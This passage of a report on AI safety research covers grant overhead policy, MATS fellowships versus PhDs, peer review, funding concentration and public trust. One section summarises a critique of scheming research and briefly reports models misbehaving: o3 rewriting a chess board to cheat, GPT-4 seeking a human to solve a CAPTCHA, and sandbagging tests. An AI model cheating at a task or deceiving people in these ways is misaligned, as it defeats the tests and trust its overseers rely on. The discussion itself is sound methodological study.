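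The government then stopped defending the cap in court. It had already dropped its NSF appeal in September 2025, and it abandoned the Defense and Energy appeals in February and March 2026. In April it let the deadline pass for taking the NIH case to the Supreme Court. It gave no public reason, according to *Trump Administration Forgoes Appeal in NIH F&A Rates Case* by FABBS, a federation of behavioural science societies. The president's budget request for 2027 still included the 15% cap.

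Congress also protected the existing system. APLU's *FY 2026 and 2027 F&A Language* (2026) collects the clauses, which require the NSF and several other agencies to apply negotiated rates as they did in fiscal year 2024. The Department of Defense may not change its rates until it has planned a transition and developed an alternative that lowers them for every university and nonprofit it funds.

Universities have proposed their own alternative, called Financial Accountability in Research (FAIR). According to *Congress Pushes Back on Trump Indirect Cost Caps* (Zhang, 2026), it would end rate negotiations and split overhead into two parts. Universities would charge most project-related support, such as facilities, information services and regulatory compliance, as a dollar amount for each project. They could add up to 15% of the total award for general services such as personnel and purchasing.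 Congress told agencies to study the model but not to adopt it yet. The associations behind it want a two-year transition.

### The 2026 grant rule

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that writes the common rules for federal grants, proposed a much broader change on 29 May 2026. Its *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026) would not change rate negotiations, because Congress had forbidden it. But *White House Proposes Indirect Changes to Indirect Costs* (Zhang, 2026) explains that the proposal would reduce overhead in other ways. Agencies would favour institutions with lower rates, "all else being equal", and political appointees would make that choice. Grants would no longer cover journal subscriptions, memberships or publication costs without an agency's approval. OMB also doubts the FAIR model, which it thinks could increase payments to large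 organisations.

The rest of the proposal is more contentious. According to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026), senior appointees would review grants before agencies issued them, and discretionary awards would have to advance the president's priorities where applicable. An agency could end a grant whenever it decided that doing so was in its own interest.

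OMB received almost 165,000 comments on the rule and had planned to bring it into force on 1 October, but a stopgap spending law that President Trump signed on 2 September forbids this until 11 December. OMB's director has since given 1 January as the earliest date, according to *Congress Delays OMB Grantmaking Rule with Stopgap Funding Bill* (Zhang, 2026). The Senate's spending bills for 2027 would keep the 2024 negotiated rates but not block the rule. In November, *Collins Supports Blocking OMB Grant Rule, Even if Not in Bills* (Quinn, 2026) reported that Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate's spending committee, supports extending the ban through another stopgap law, as do Democrats. The outcome was still open in early December.

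### Consequences for AI labs

Alignment groups get little federal money, so the immediate effect on most of them is small. A professor with a federal grant might even have gained from a 15% cap at first. If the NSF had kept a $1 million grant the same size, the lab's direct budget would have risen from $625,000 to $869,565, the same as a nonprofit would get under Coefficient Giving's terms. The university would have lost about $245,000 and probably recovered some of that by charging the lab for servers or office space, or by employing fewer people to process the lab's orders.

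The larger risk is to the private grants that universities accept at a loss. Coefficient Giving's limit is lower than the cap that universities called disastrous in court, and the NIH pointed to foundations' low rates to defend that cap. Universities reply that foundation money is a small part of their research income and that foundations often let them charge more costs directly. They can afford a few grants at 10% while federal grants pay for most of the shared buildings and staff. If federal overhead payments fell sharply, universities would have more reason to refuse the low-rate grants that many academic alignment researchers depend on.

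OMB's preference for low overhead rates could help nonprofits that apply for federal money. An alignment charity without a negotiated rate would charge 15%, compared with Yale's 67%, even if it recorded its rent as a direct cost. But the preference applies only when proposals are otherwise equal.

The termination clause would matter more to universities. A department that promises students funding for the whole degree would have to replace any grant that an agency ended early. NDIF would be exposed too, because it depends on an NSF grant. AI is one of the few fields in which the administration wants to concentrate NSF spending, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. That might protect AI labs in general, but it is harder to predict whether political reviewers would see alignment research as part of that priority.

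The FAIR model could make the most practical difference to a lab that rents its chips. If universities charged for support project by project, renting a server for $400,000 would no longer automatically add $240,000 in overhead. The lab could then choose between buying and renting based on price and how long it expects to need the chips.

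## Training students and fellows

When a university charges tuition to a grant, part of the money pays to train a researcher. Nonprofits cannot normally award degrees, so those that want to train newcomers offer fellowships instead. The largest such programme in AI safety, MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security), started in the winter of 2021–22. In 2026 it added an autumn cohort, making three a year.

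### What each route involves

A US PhD in computer science usually takes five or six years. Students spend much of the first two on graduate courses and then sit a qualifying exam. They then do research under one professor, their adviser, and write a dissertation, which a committee of professors must approve before they get the degree. A British PhD takes three or four years and has little coursework. At the end, two examiners, usually including one from another university, question the student about the thesis. In both countries, a doctorate is the normal way into a postdoc or a professorship, and so into running a university lab.

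A MATS fellowship lasts 12 weeks, full-time, in Berkeley or London. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, each fellow works on a research project and can expect at least an hour a week with a mentor. MATS also employs research managers, who meet most fellows weekly and help when a project gets stuck. Fellows write a research plan halfway through and present their results at a symposium, but there is no examination. Those with a strong project and their mentor's support can apply for a further 6 or 12 months funded by MATS, and about 80% of recent applicants for this extension succeeded.

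The Astra Fellowship is longer, with the current round scheduled from September 2026 to February 2027. Constellation runs it from the Berkeley office where Truthful AI works.

| | PhD, UC Berkeley | MATS | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Five or six years | 12 weeks, plus an optional 6 or 12 months | About five months |
| Monthly pay | $3,174–$4,480 | $6,400, plus housing and weekday meals | $8,400 |
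| Computing | Campus cluster, public programmes or the adviser's grant | Up to $8,000 a month, or $16,000 on technical tracks | About $15,000 a month for empirical research |
| Supervision | An adviser with several students | 100 mentors for 120 fellows | A senior mentor |
| Result | An examined thesis and a degree | A talk and often a paper | Research, and help with finding a job |

The mentor numbers come from MATS's *Summer 2026*, and the computing budgets come from MATS's call for its winter 2027 cohort and from Constellation. At $3 per chip-hour, Astra's budget would pay for about seven high-end chips running all month, while a typical academic can use about four.

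### Getting a place

MATS received 2,210 completed applications for summer 2026 and made about 120 offers, an admission rate of 5.4%, according to its *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*. Two years earlier it received 1,184 applications. Transformer reported a roughly 20-fold rise in applications over three years, so if both figures are right, most of the growth came before 2024. Żurek (2026) found in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that many other fellowships admit fewer than 3% of applicants.

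MATS forbids applicants to write any part of the application with a language model, unless a test allows it. In the summer 2026 round, MATS used language models to screen out the weakest applicants and score many of the rest. About 600 people then applied to particular mentors, who ranked them. The final choice resembles PhD admissions, in which professors pick the students they want to supervise.

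When selection is this competitive, luck is bound to play some part in who gets in. Żurek points out that even the best assessment methods predict job performance only moderately well, and that reviewers with thousands of applications can spend very little time on each.

### Where MATS alumni go

MATS says on its website that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. In an earlier appeal for donations, Ryan Kidd, who co-founded and runs MATS, gave a figure of 80% for pre-2025 alumni and said that 10% had founded AI safety organisations or teams. The newer figure may be lower only because recent alumni have had less time to find a job.

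Neither figure is broken down by nonprofits, companies, governments and PhD programmes. The closest breakdown covers the 36 fellows who took the extension in spring 2024. MATS reported that by that December, 33% (12 fellows) were doing independent research, 22% (eight) were pursuing a PhD, 17% (six) had not found a job and 6% (two) were at technical safety organisations. Independent research usually means living on a small grant without an employer, so five months after a selective programme, only a few of these fellows had ordinary jobs in the field. However, the group is small, and the field has grown since.

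### What the alumni figures can show

In a 2024 survey of alumni from the first four MATS programmes, 78% of respondents were working on alignment. Only 72 alumni replied, or 46% of those from the four programmes, and people whose careers are going well are more likely to answer such surveys. The true share would be 36% if everyone who did not reply had left the field, and 90% if they had all stayed. An analysis of a later survey, which 123 alumni answered in 2025, warns about this bias and advises readers to treat the results as an upper bound on MATS's impact.

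Even a complete count would not show what the programme changed, because MATS picks people who were already likely to succeed. In the 2024 survey, 30% of respondents said they would have come without any stipend, and such keen people might well have found their own way into the field. Of those asked about their publications, 78% said the work "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, but "possibly" is a weak claim and people are poor judges of what they would otherwise have done.

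No other programme has better evidence than MATS. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to the field, examined 17 programmes in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026) and found that none had published a comparison of its participants with the applicants it rejected. Only two reported the response rate of the survey behind their claims. MATS was among the most open of the 17.

Thomas-Walters suggests measuring a programme's effect with the scores it already gives applicants. Applicants who narrowly got in and those who narrowly missed are probably about equally able, so a difference between the two groups 18 months later would mostly be due to the programme. Whether someone works full-time on AI safety is often public, so the study would not need a survey. A single cohort has too few people near the cutoff, so several programmes would have to pool their data. The method also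 measures the effect only on borderline applicants, so it would reveal little about the strongest fellows, who may matter most.

Kidd replied that MATS mainly tries to get people into the field faster, and that its strongest applicants would presumably go elsewhere if they had better options. That is decent evidence that fellows benefit, but weaker evidence that the field does, because a fellow who gets a job may have taken it from someone just as good.

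### Truthful AI's former fellows

Truthful AI trains people through these programmes without running one itself. MATS's *Owain Evans* credits its director with mentoring more than 30 junior researchers through MATS and others. Evans listed 39 by name in September 2025, going back to 2016, with their current jobs. Sorted by type of employer, they were in these places:

| Where the mentees were in September 2025 | Number |
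|---|---|
| Large AI companies (six of them at Anthropic) | 11 |
| Nonprofits, including Apollo Research before it converted | 9 |
| Universities, three of them as PhD students | 5 |
| Government AI institutes | 4 |
| Other companies | 4 |
| Independent | 3 |
| Still MATS fellows | 3 |

Only two of the 39, Jan Betley and James Chua, worked at Truthful AI, and both had been mentees in 2024. Evans also advised people who wanted to join the group to apply to Astra, and expected to hire some of the fellows. This is a good way for a small group to recruit, since the group can watch someone work for several months while Constellation pays the stipend. But Truthful AI has trained far more people than it has kept, and the large AI companies have gained the most.

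Evans compiled this list of his own successes as a mentor, so it has the same weakness as the MATS figures. It also covers a period before Truthful AI existed. He mentored at least 12 of the 39 before 2019, mostly while working at Oxford.

### Who pays, and who vouches for the result

Coefficient Giving is the main funder of MATS. Kidd put the cost of each extra fellow at $40,800 in the appeal for the 2026 programmes. The cost has probably risen, because the stipend and basic computing budget for summer 2027 alone come to $43,200, although some fellows may not spend their whole computing budget.

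That sum leaves out the mentors, who volunteer. Their employers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute, in effect pay for their time. The minimum of 12 hours per fellow would cost about $2,250 at the middle of Transluce's salary range. The full cost is higher, since mentors also read drafts and choose among applicants, but it is still small compared with the rest. Mentors' time is more scarce than expensive, but employers have a reason to lend it because they get an early look at people they might hire. Companies also run their own programmes. OpenAI's first safety fellowship, from September 2026 to February 2027, pairs fellows with OpenAI mentors and gives them desks at Constellation.

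Supervising PhD students is part of a professor's job, so the university pays for that time through the professor's salary. The university also vouches for the degree, which gives the degree value to employers who have never heard of the adviser.

A fellowship provides a mentor's reference instead of a degree. Within the field, that reference may count for more. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who gave little weight to academic references because "every professor says their students are brilliant". They trusted the judgement of safety researchers they knew. Outside the field, a mentor's reference counts for much less, and Żurek notes that some government jobs require a particular degree.

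The interviewees also thought that three months was often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well under close supervision. Several years of a PhD would give better evidence, if the employer trusted the adviser.

### The founders' doctorates

The founders of nonprofits are the clearest example of how these organizations rely on university training. All seven founders of FAR AI, Truthful AI and Transluce did doctoral work at American research universities.

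| Founder | Nonprofit | University | Stage when the nonprofit began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Gleave | FAR AI | UC Berkeley | Student, finished in 2023 |
| Scott Emmons | FAR AI | UC Berkeley | Student |
| Claudia Shi | FAR AI | Columbia | Student |
| Ethan Perez | FAR AI | New York University | Just finished |
| Owain Evans | Truthful AI | MIT | Finished in 2015 |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Transluce | Stanford | Finished in 2018 |
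| Sarah Schwettmann | Transluce | MIT | Finished |

Supporting a PhD student at Irvine for five years costs roughly 11 times Kidd's figure for a MATS place, even before overhead. No alignment nonprofit pays for anything comparable. Grants cover much of what universities spend on this training. Part of what looks like a subsidy from universities came from Open Philanthropy, the nonprofits' main donor, which also paid to open the Berkeley centre where Gleave studied.

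A smaller share of junior researchers have come through doctoral programmes. In the 2024 MATS survey, 40% of respondents had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, 40% had a master's and 20% had a PhD. Nonprofits still work with university students, as Truthful AI did for its paper on insecure code. Universities and their students also benefit. The two students involved gained a *Nature* paper, and eight of the 36 fellows from 2024 took what they had learned at MATS into a PhD.

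Universities trained nearly all the people who lead these nonprofits, and gave most of the others at least a first degree. The nonprofits add a short, intensive stage at the end of this training. They have not yet had to replace the earlier stages, which would be hard to do.

### Whether to start a PhD now

Someone who applies this winter would start a PhD in autumn 2027 and finish around 2032 or 2033. Many people in AI safety expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can, to arrive before then, so they think the degree would come too late to be useful. Kidd, who spent 2017 to 2023 on a PhD in physics, expects AGI within a few years and does not think safety research requires a doctorate. Kidd nevertheless wrote that the best option for many rejected applicants is a PhD in computer science or a job at an ordinary technology company,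 and admitted that this can be "deeply unsatisfying" for people who think AGI is near.

The argument from time assumes that a student's useful work begins at graduation, but in this field it often begins much earlier. Gleave was still a student when the attack on KataGo came out. One respondent to the 2024 survey had brought an idea from MATS back to Imperial College London to turn it into a PhD project. Students can also leave, and another respondent was about to pause a PhD to join Anthropic. However, courses and exams take up much of the first two years, which matter most to someone who expects AGI by 2030.

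A PhD is also the safer choice if forecasts of AGI are wrong. A student's funding is fairly secure, while a fellow has money for a few months and then needs a job or another grant. If AGI is arriving sooner than a student expected, they have missed a few years of full-time research but can still switch to it. A fellow who expected AGI by 2030 and does not see it may reach 35 without the degree needed to become a professor.

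AI is also changing the jobs that either route leads to. Organisations in the MATS interviews expected that within two to five years they would need fewer junior people to run experiments, because AI agents would do more of that work. They expected to place more value on "research taste", the ability to pick promising questions and drop bad ones, which they found the hardest skill to teach. Spending years choosing one's own problems with an experienced adviser might be a good way to acquire it, though possibly a slow one, and an adviser whose instincts come from working on an earlier kind of AI may not be the best teacher.

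The choice between a PhD and a fellowship depends most on what other offers a newcomer has. Someone with a job offer from a good safety team has little reason to turn it down for a PhD, because the job also provides mentoring. Someone without such an offer can apply to both, since a 12-week fellowship fits into the summer before a PhD or, with the supervisor's consent, into the PhD itself. One respondent reported that taking a break from their PhD for a fellowship slightly harmed their relationship with their supervisor.

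### Too few supervisors

Żurek estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete AI safety fellowships in 2026. Kidd puts the field at 2,000 to 4,000 full-time staff, so one year's fellows may equal half the field or more. Some will take a second fellowship, and others already have jobs or PhD places to return to, but the field still cannot create posts at that rate.

According to the MATS interviews, the problem is limited supervision. Each senior researcher can guide only a few juniors well, so even organisations with money to spend hire people who need little help. Resolution, the largest of the new nonprofits, has the same policy. More fellowships therefore leave more people waiting to be hired, unless their alumni quickly become supervisors. Żurek thinks new programmes for more senior people would still be worthwhile, and Kidd has proposed a one-to-two-year residency for senior researchers.

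Research managers are a cheaper remedy. Żurek notes that they don't need to be outstanding researchers, but they can keep several projects moving and leave the mentor free to judge the ideas. Daniel Filan, one of Evans's first mentees, is now a senior research manager at MATS.

Universities have thousands of professors who supervise students, but researchers in the nonprofits often object that most of these professors have thought little about alignment, so their students learn good method but get poor advice on what to study. That objection was stronger when few departments took the subject seriously. Interest has grown since, though the evidence is thin and mostly predates 2026. Saphra remarked that universities were not short of applicants, and Transformer reported that demand for advisers had drawn some academics who study language processing into interpretability. Saphra and a co-author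 had described the attraction in 2024: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." The rise in MATS applications in 2026 is firmer evidence of interest, but in fellowships, and many of the 2,210 applicants may not want to spend five years on a degree.

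## Peer review, funders and public trust

Within AI safety, a mentor's recommendation can get a newcomer hired, and people may believe a finding because they know the researcher's name. Outsiders who don't know the names, such as civil servants or biologists, need other reasons to trust a finding. They can check whether expert reviewers accepted the paper, whether other groups have repeated the experiment, whether the code and data are open, whether the institution has a reputation to lose, and whether the funder has a stake in the result. Universities have longer-established reputations than nonprofits, but they often do no better on the other criteria.

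### How much peer review proves

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences. Volunteer reviewers score each submission, the researchers reply to the criticism, and a senior reviewer called an area chair recommends a decision. *Rejoinder* (2026) reports that a paper typically gets three to five scores and that ICML 2026, the largest machine learning conference up to then, received 26,600 submissions.

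The organisers of NeurIPS, another leading conference, have twice sent some papers to two separate committees to see whether they would agree. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) summarises the results. In 2021 the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, and each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. A smaller experiment in 2014 gave almost the same result. Each committee accepted a little under a quarter of the papers, so choosing at random, each would have accepted only about a quarter of the other's choices. Review is therefore much better than chance, but reviewers can easily reject a good paper.

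Huang also estimated that a second committee would have reversed 20–25% of decisions at ICLR, a third major conference, between 2017 and 2025. The rate showed no clear trend, although submissions grew from 489 to 11,663. The true rate may be somewhat higher, since the method overstated agreement when Huang tested it against the 2021 experiment.

Many researchers believe that reviews have got worse, partly because tired reviewers hand the job to a chatbot. Pangram, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, judged 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 to be entirely AI-generated. Pangram has an interest in a high figure, but its software labelled no human review from 2022 as fully AI-written. *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (Kuznetsov, Nayak et al., 2026) found no consistent fall in the quality of the typical review. It measured how much a review contained, whether it asked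 for specific changes and whether it referred to particular parts of the paper. These are sensible measures, but an AI-written review could do well on all of them and still be wrong.

Review is also slow. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". Truthful AI's paper on insecure code took almost a year to reach *Nature*.

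### Open code and repeated experiments

Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to check 56,800 papers from five AI conferences. Among experimental papers, the share that came with both code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. The rise began before conferences introduced reproducibility checklists, so changing habits probably mattered more than rules.

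Coakley and colleagues estimate that independent researchers could reproduce 64% of the papers from 2024, up from 28% in 2014. This estimate is much less certain than the figures on sharing because it relies on an earlier study that reproduced six of seven papers with code and data, and five of 15 with data alone. A few different results in that study would have changed the estimate a lot.

Nonprofits can publish their code as easily as universities can, and replication by a rival group is stronger evidence than acceptance by a journal. University researchers made the finding about insecure code more credible by reproducing it. Some of them also made it more precise, because they did not find the effect in most open models.

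Results are harder to replicate when a nonprofit tests a model before its release, as Transluce did with o3. Nobody else can check the results until the public version appears, and that version may behave differently. A university lab that refuses such confidential work avoids this problem but cannot warn anyone about the model before its release.

### Forums and a small community

Transformer's 2025 article on insularity argued that AI safety researchers had built their own system for training people, funding projects and sharing results, which avoided academia's delays but also lost some of its safeguards. Some researchers publish first on LessWrong, a web forum, or on the more selective Alignment Forum. To join the Alignment Forum, researchers must win the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough.

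David Krueger wrote in 2023 that researchers outside universities usually gave him three reasons for not publishing in the traditional way. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, or that they were too busy.

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes the drawbacks of working outside peer review in one field, mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computation a neural network performs from the numbers inside it. Academics who study language processing had been looking inside language models since about 2016 and had a popular workshop by 2018. AI safety researchers entered the field from about 2021, often from outside machine learning. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against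 publishing at all because it might help companies build more dangerous systems.

Academics soon complained that the newcomers were reinventing their methods. One such method is activation patching, in which a researcher copies internal numbers from one run of a model into another to find which part causes a behaviour. A popular guide for newcomers credited it to a 2022 paper, although two groups had used it in 2020.

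Researchers who don't know older work can also make mistakes. Academics had trained small programs called probes to read grammatical information from a model's internal numbers. Without careful controls, many probes seemed to get more information from random numbers than from a trained model. A newcomer who had not read this work could easily have made the same mistake.

Saphra and Wiegreffe do not put all the blame on the newcomers. Many academics did not know the forums existed, and the safety researchers brought energy and money that made the whole subject popular.

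Social ties in the field are closer than in most sciences. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, according to Transformer, and it has hired people from Coefficient Giving. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder had worked at OpenAI and is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. Transformer's sources thought that people generally handled such conflicts of interest in good faith, though outsiders can't easily check this.

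Close ties can also help ideas spread before there is enough evidence for them. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers. Google DeepMind cut back some of its work on the subject in late 2025.

### The comparison with ape language

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), by twelve researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. It describes how trainers noted down impressive signs and ignored the rest. The psychologist Herb Terrace at Columbia University then recorded every exchange between a chimpanzee called Nim and its trainers. The recordings showed that the trainers had been prompting the signs without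 realising it. Funders withdrew after Terrace published the result.

Summerfield and colleagues found similar weaknesses in the research on scheming, including reliance on striking anecdotes, missing control conditions, unclear theory and language that attributes human intentions to models. In one well-known story, GPT-4 tried to hire a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA. Retellings often leave out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

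In another study, researchers tested whether models would "sandbag", or hide their abilities. They told a model to give wrong answers about dangerous subjects, and it did, but one would also expect this from a model that was simply following instructions.

As far as they could tell, none of the main papers they discussed had passed formal peer review. They also thought that a small, close-knit group of people who expected superintelligence soon was likely to over-interpret "rogue" behaviour. But they accepted that OpenAI's o3 really did try to cheat at chess, since it attempted to rewrite the board in 74% of its games, and they praised the field's high standards for releasing data and code.

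The criticism of methods is convincing, and better control conditions, like the educational requests for insecure code in Truthful AI's experiment, would answer much of it. The comparison with ape research is weaker as an argument for universities, because most of the ape researchers were academics. Their mistakes lasted for years within the ordinary system of science, until a sceptic collected data that others could count. Companies also produced some of the most disputed evidence on scheming, so the criticism does not apply only to nonprofits.

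### Replies to the critics

Several readers of Transformer's article thought it unfair. One called most of the critique "a few years out of date", since training programmes now recruit well beyond the original community, and doubted that academia would prove less insular in a fair comparison. Another wrote that most MATS fellows publish at a main conference, and that the UK AI Security Institute had started a £15 million grant programme that drew in traditional academics.

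*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a count of papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2026, partly supports the claim about MATS. It lists MATS as leading 48 safety papers, more than any other organisation in the count. MATS has had several hundred fellows, so 48 papers are too few to show that most of them publish at these conferences. But the count leaves out workshops and other conferences, and some fellows' papers probably appear under another organisation's name.

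The comparison with academia is harder to settle, but AI research in general is also insular. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) found that academics and company researchers coauthor preprints much less often than they would if authors mixed at random. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) sorted 6,442 papers by vocabulary and found that only 9.5% used terms from both safety and ethics. Safety researchers at universities probably contribute to the gap between the two fields as much as those at nonprofits.

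Forums also give faster feedback than conferences. A serious objection can appear within hours, and everyone can read it. Conference reviews may be just as good, but they arrive months later and may come from someone with little interest in the subject. Transformer, though critical of LessWrong, credits it with detailed and good-natured discussion that traditional venues rarely match. But nobody has to review a forum post, so an obscure one may get no criticism.

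### Who pays

Nonprofits that are independent of AI companies often depend on one donor. Coefficient Giving has provided all of Resolution's funding so far, and it has also been the main funder of some university groups. Its grants made up roughly 78% of the income of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, if the institute raised little elsewhere after 2016.

Coefficient Giving's influence across the field looks larger or smaller depending on what one counts. In the conference count, 120 safety papers acknowledged Open Philanthropy, its former name, while ten acknowledged the Long-Term Future Fund, which ranked second among philanthropic funders. But 120 is only about 5% of the papers, so most conference work on safety has not relied on Coefficient Giving, or at least does not acknowledge it.

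A dominant donor can shape research without interfering, because applicants can guess what it likes and choose their topics accordingly. Saphra and Wiegreffe warned that mechanistic interpretability could lose some of its funding if alignment researchers lost faith in it. The publication Transformer gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving and still published a long criticism of the donor's influence, which suggests that the donor tolerates some dissent. A junior researcher whose salary depends on the next grant may feel less secure about criticizing it, though.

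Universities are more exposed to company influence than their reputation suggests. In the conference count, Google DeepMind led 42 safety papers, but its employees were authors on 107. The other 65 presumably include many by university groups with a DeepMind co-author. Academics have a career reason to seek such partners. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) cites Liang and colleagues (2024), who found that papers from company teams were more likely to be highly cited. Some professors also work for a company while keeping a part-time university post.

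Company employees usually need their employer's permission to publish, so a co-author at a company can affect what a university lab reports. The free credits that companies give academics create a weaker dependence, because a lab that relies on them has some reason not to annoy the provider. Nonprofits face similar pressure when they earn money from AI companies, as Transluce may, which is why FAR AI caps such income.

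Federal grants let a professor avoid depending on companies or philanthropists for money, but they bring political risk, especially if the White House's proposed grant rule takes effect. A study that embarrassed an AI company might be acceptable to one administration but not the next, though tenure would at least protect the professor's job.

### Publishing and the hardest problems

Another worry about universities is that they push people towards easy problems. Members of the Effective Altruism Forum argued over this in 2020. Some thought the huge amount of academic work on neighbouring subjects must add up to a large contribution to alignment, while others replied that people trying to solve a different problem seldom solve alignment by accident.

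*The role of academia in AI Safety*, a 2022 forum post, argued that AI safety should become a respected academic field because the public relies on academia to tell knowledge from quackery, and because writing papers forces researchers to produce concrete results. One commenter replied that the pressure to publish leads academics to study what they can do with current systems and pick quick subproblems, while understanding the core difficulties of alignment is slower and less certain to yield a paper. The post's author thought this was exaggerated, believing that breakthroughs come from people who know a problem in detail and that AI safety, which could hardly measure its progress, would benefit from a little more pressure to produce results.

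Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who works outside universities, replied that the post mixed several claims. He agreed that more academics should work on alignment, but saw no reason to move money away from nonprofits and independent researchers. He thought academia suited some people and some of the projects he wanted to see, but was a terrible fit for others. He also warned against endowing professorships in AI safety, because he expected universities to take the money and relabel their existing work. He considered a grant for a particular project under Jacob Steinhardt or Stuart Russell different, because a donor could compare it with projects elsewhere. The post's author accepted that each case should be decided on its merits.

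Byrnes's last point was that wishing for well-defined problems won't give them to a young field. This is the strongest reply to the post, because peer review works best when reviewers agree on what would count as a solution. When they don't, a careful paper on an unfamiliar question may do worse than one that reports a small improvement on a familiar test.

The conference count gives some evidence on what gets published. It assigns each of its 2,328 safety papers to one topic.

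| Topic | Papers, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 |
| Training models to behave as intended | 457 |
| Resistance to adversarial inputs | 298 |
| Red-teaming (searching for harmful behaviour) | 286 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 |
| Agent foundations (the theory of goal-directed systems) | 27 |
| Control of untrustworthy models | 9 |
| Models deliberately trained to misbehave, for study | 5 |

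The last four topics make up about 3% of the total, although several nonprofits consider them central. That fits the complaint about incentives but doesn't prove it. Some of these topics are only a few years old, and people who work on them may prefer to publish elsewhere. Control research also consists largely of experiments on current models, so it should suit a conference quite well.

A nonprofit that must renew its grant every year or two also has reason to choose work that will show results before the renewal. But its donor may accept a useful tool or a blog post, where a university department would want a paper.

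### Counting papers by institution

By the same count, safety papers made up 8.3% of accepted papers in 2026, up from 0.3% in 2019. The 2026 figure covers only ICLR and ICML.

MATS led the most papers, with 48, followed by Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. Mila's total is probably too high, because the classifier credited non-commercial organisations more readily. The companies come out ahead when every paper with at least one affiliated author is counted, with 107 for Google DeepMind, 74 for OpenAI and 51 for Anthropic.

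Most of the growth has come from people outside these organisations. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a safety organisation or funder on the list. In 2026, 150 of 954 did, or about 16%. The count does not sort the rest by employer, but ordinary university groups presumably wrote many of them. If so, universities contribute far more to published safety research than the 2025 headcount, which missed many academics, suggests.

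Universities are more prominent in a broader count of AI safety research. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from ETO, a research-tracking project at Georgetown University, estimated that researchers published about 45,000 articles related to AI safety between 2018 and 2023. Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford produced the most. The definition includes almost anything commonly linked to safety or security, so much of this work has little to do with whether AI systems pursue their intended aims.

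*What holds AI safety together?*, by two social science PhD students, mapped co-authorship across 200 papers that specialists regard as important, with 1,815 authors in total. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced the most papers, but elite universities were better connected. Many of the best-connected authors had changed institutions mid-career, often moving between a university and a company.

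A forum reader quickly pointed out that MATS alone had contributed to about 185 papers, many of them probably missing from the sample. Fellows and mentors often list their university on a paper that began in a nonprofit's programme, which would make universities look more central than they are. The two students agreed that this might have distorted their result and promised to check. Few conference reviewers would have known about MATS's list of papers, so this was a good example of forum criticism working as its defenders say it does.

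Even a perfect count of conference papers would have other problems. A paper with authors at three institutions has no single home, and both CHAI and FAR AI claimed the KataGo attack, for example. Conference counts also leave out preprints, reports and blog posts, which probably hurts nonprofits most. Docent and the early test of o3 would add nothing to Transluce's total, however many people they helped. A count also gives a paper that nobody read the same weight as one that changed how companies train models.

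### What surveys can tell

The Pew Research Center found in 2024 that the vast majority of American adults were confident that scientists would act in the public's interest. Transformer contrasts the trust that scientists inherit with the position of AI safety researchers, who do not always consider themselves scientists. The survey covered scientists in general, so it does not show whether people would trust a nonprofit's engineer less than a professor, or either more than a company's researcher.

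People can worry about AI without trusting the people who study it. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) reports that most Americans do not want AI to continue on its present course, but argues that the safety movement has traditionally excluded the public by design. Someone who is angry about data centres or lost jobs may never have heard of alignment research.

Experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) had more specific views. One objected to the common belief that AI companies must know best because they employ the best scientists, because the companies also profit from making their models look robust. Another thought companies should become more academic if they wanted people to see their research as rigorous. A third suspected the AI safety community of prejudice against academia, because much of the research it admires came from elsewhere. Interviews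 like these show what kinds of distrust exist, but not how common they are.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written for governments, puts an asterisk beside every reference that a for-profit AI company published or that has mostly company authors. University and nonprofit papers get no mark, so the report treats the two as equally independent of the industry. A university paper with two company employees among its five authors also goes unmarked, as does a nonprofit's paper that an AI company paid for.
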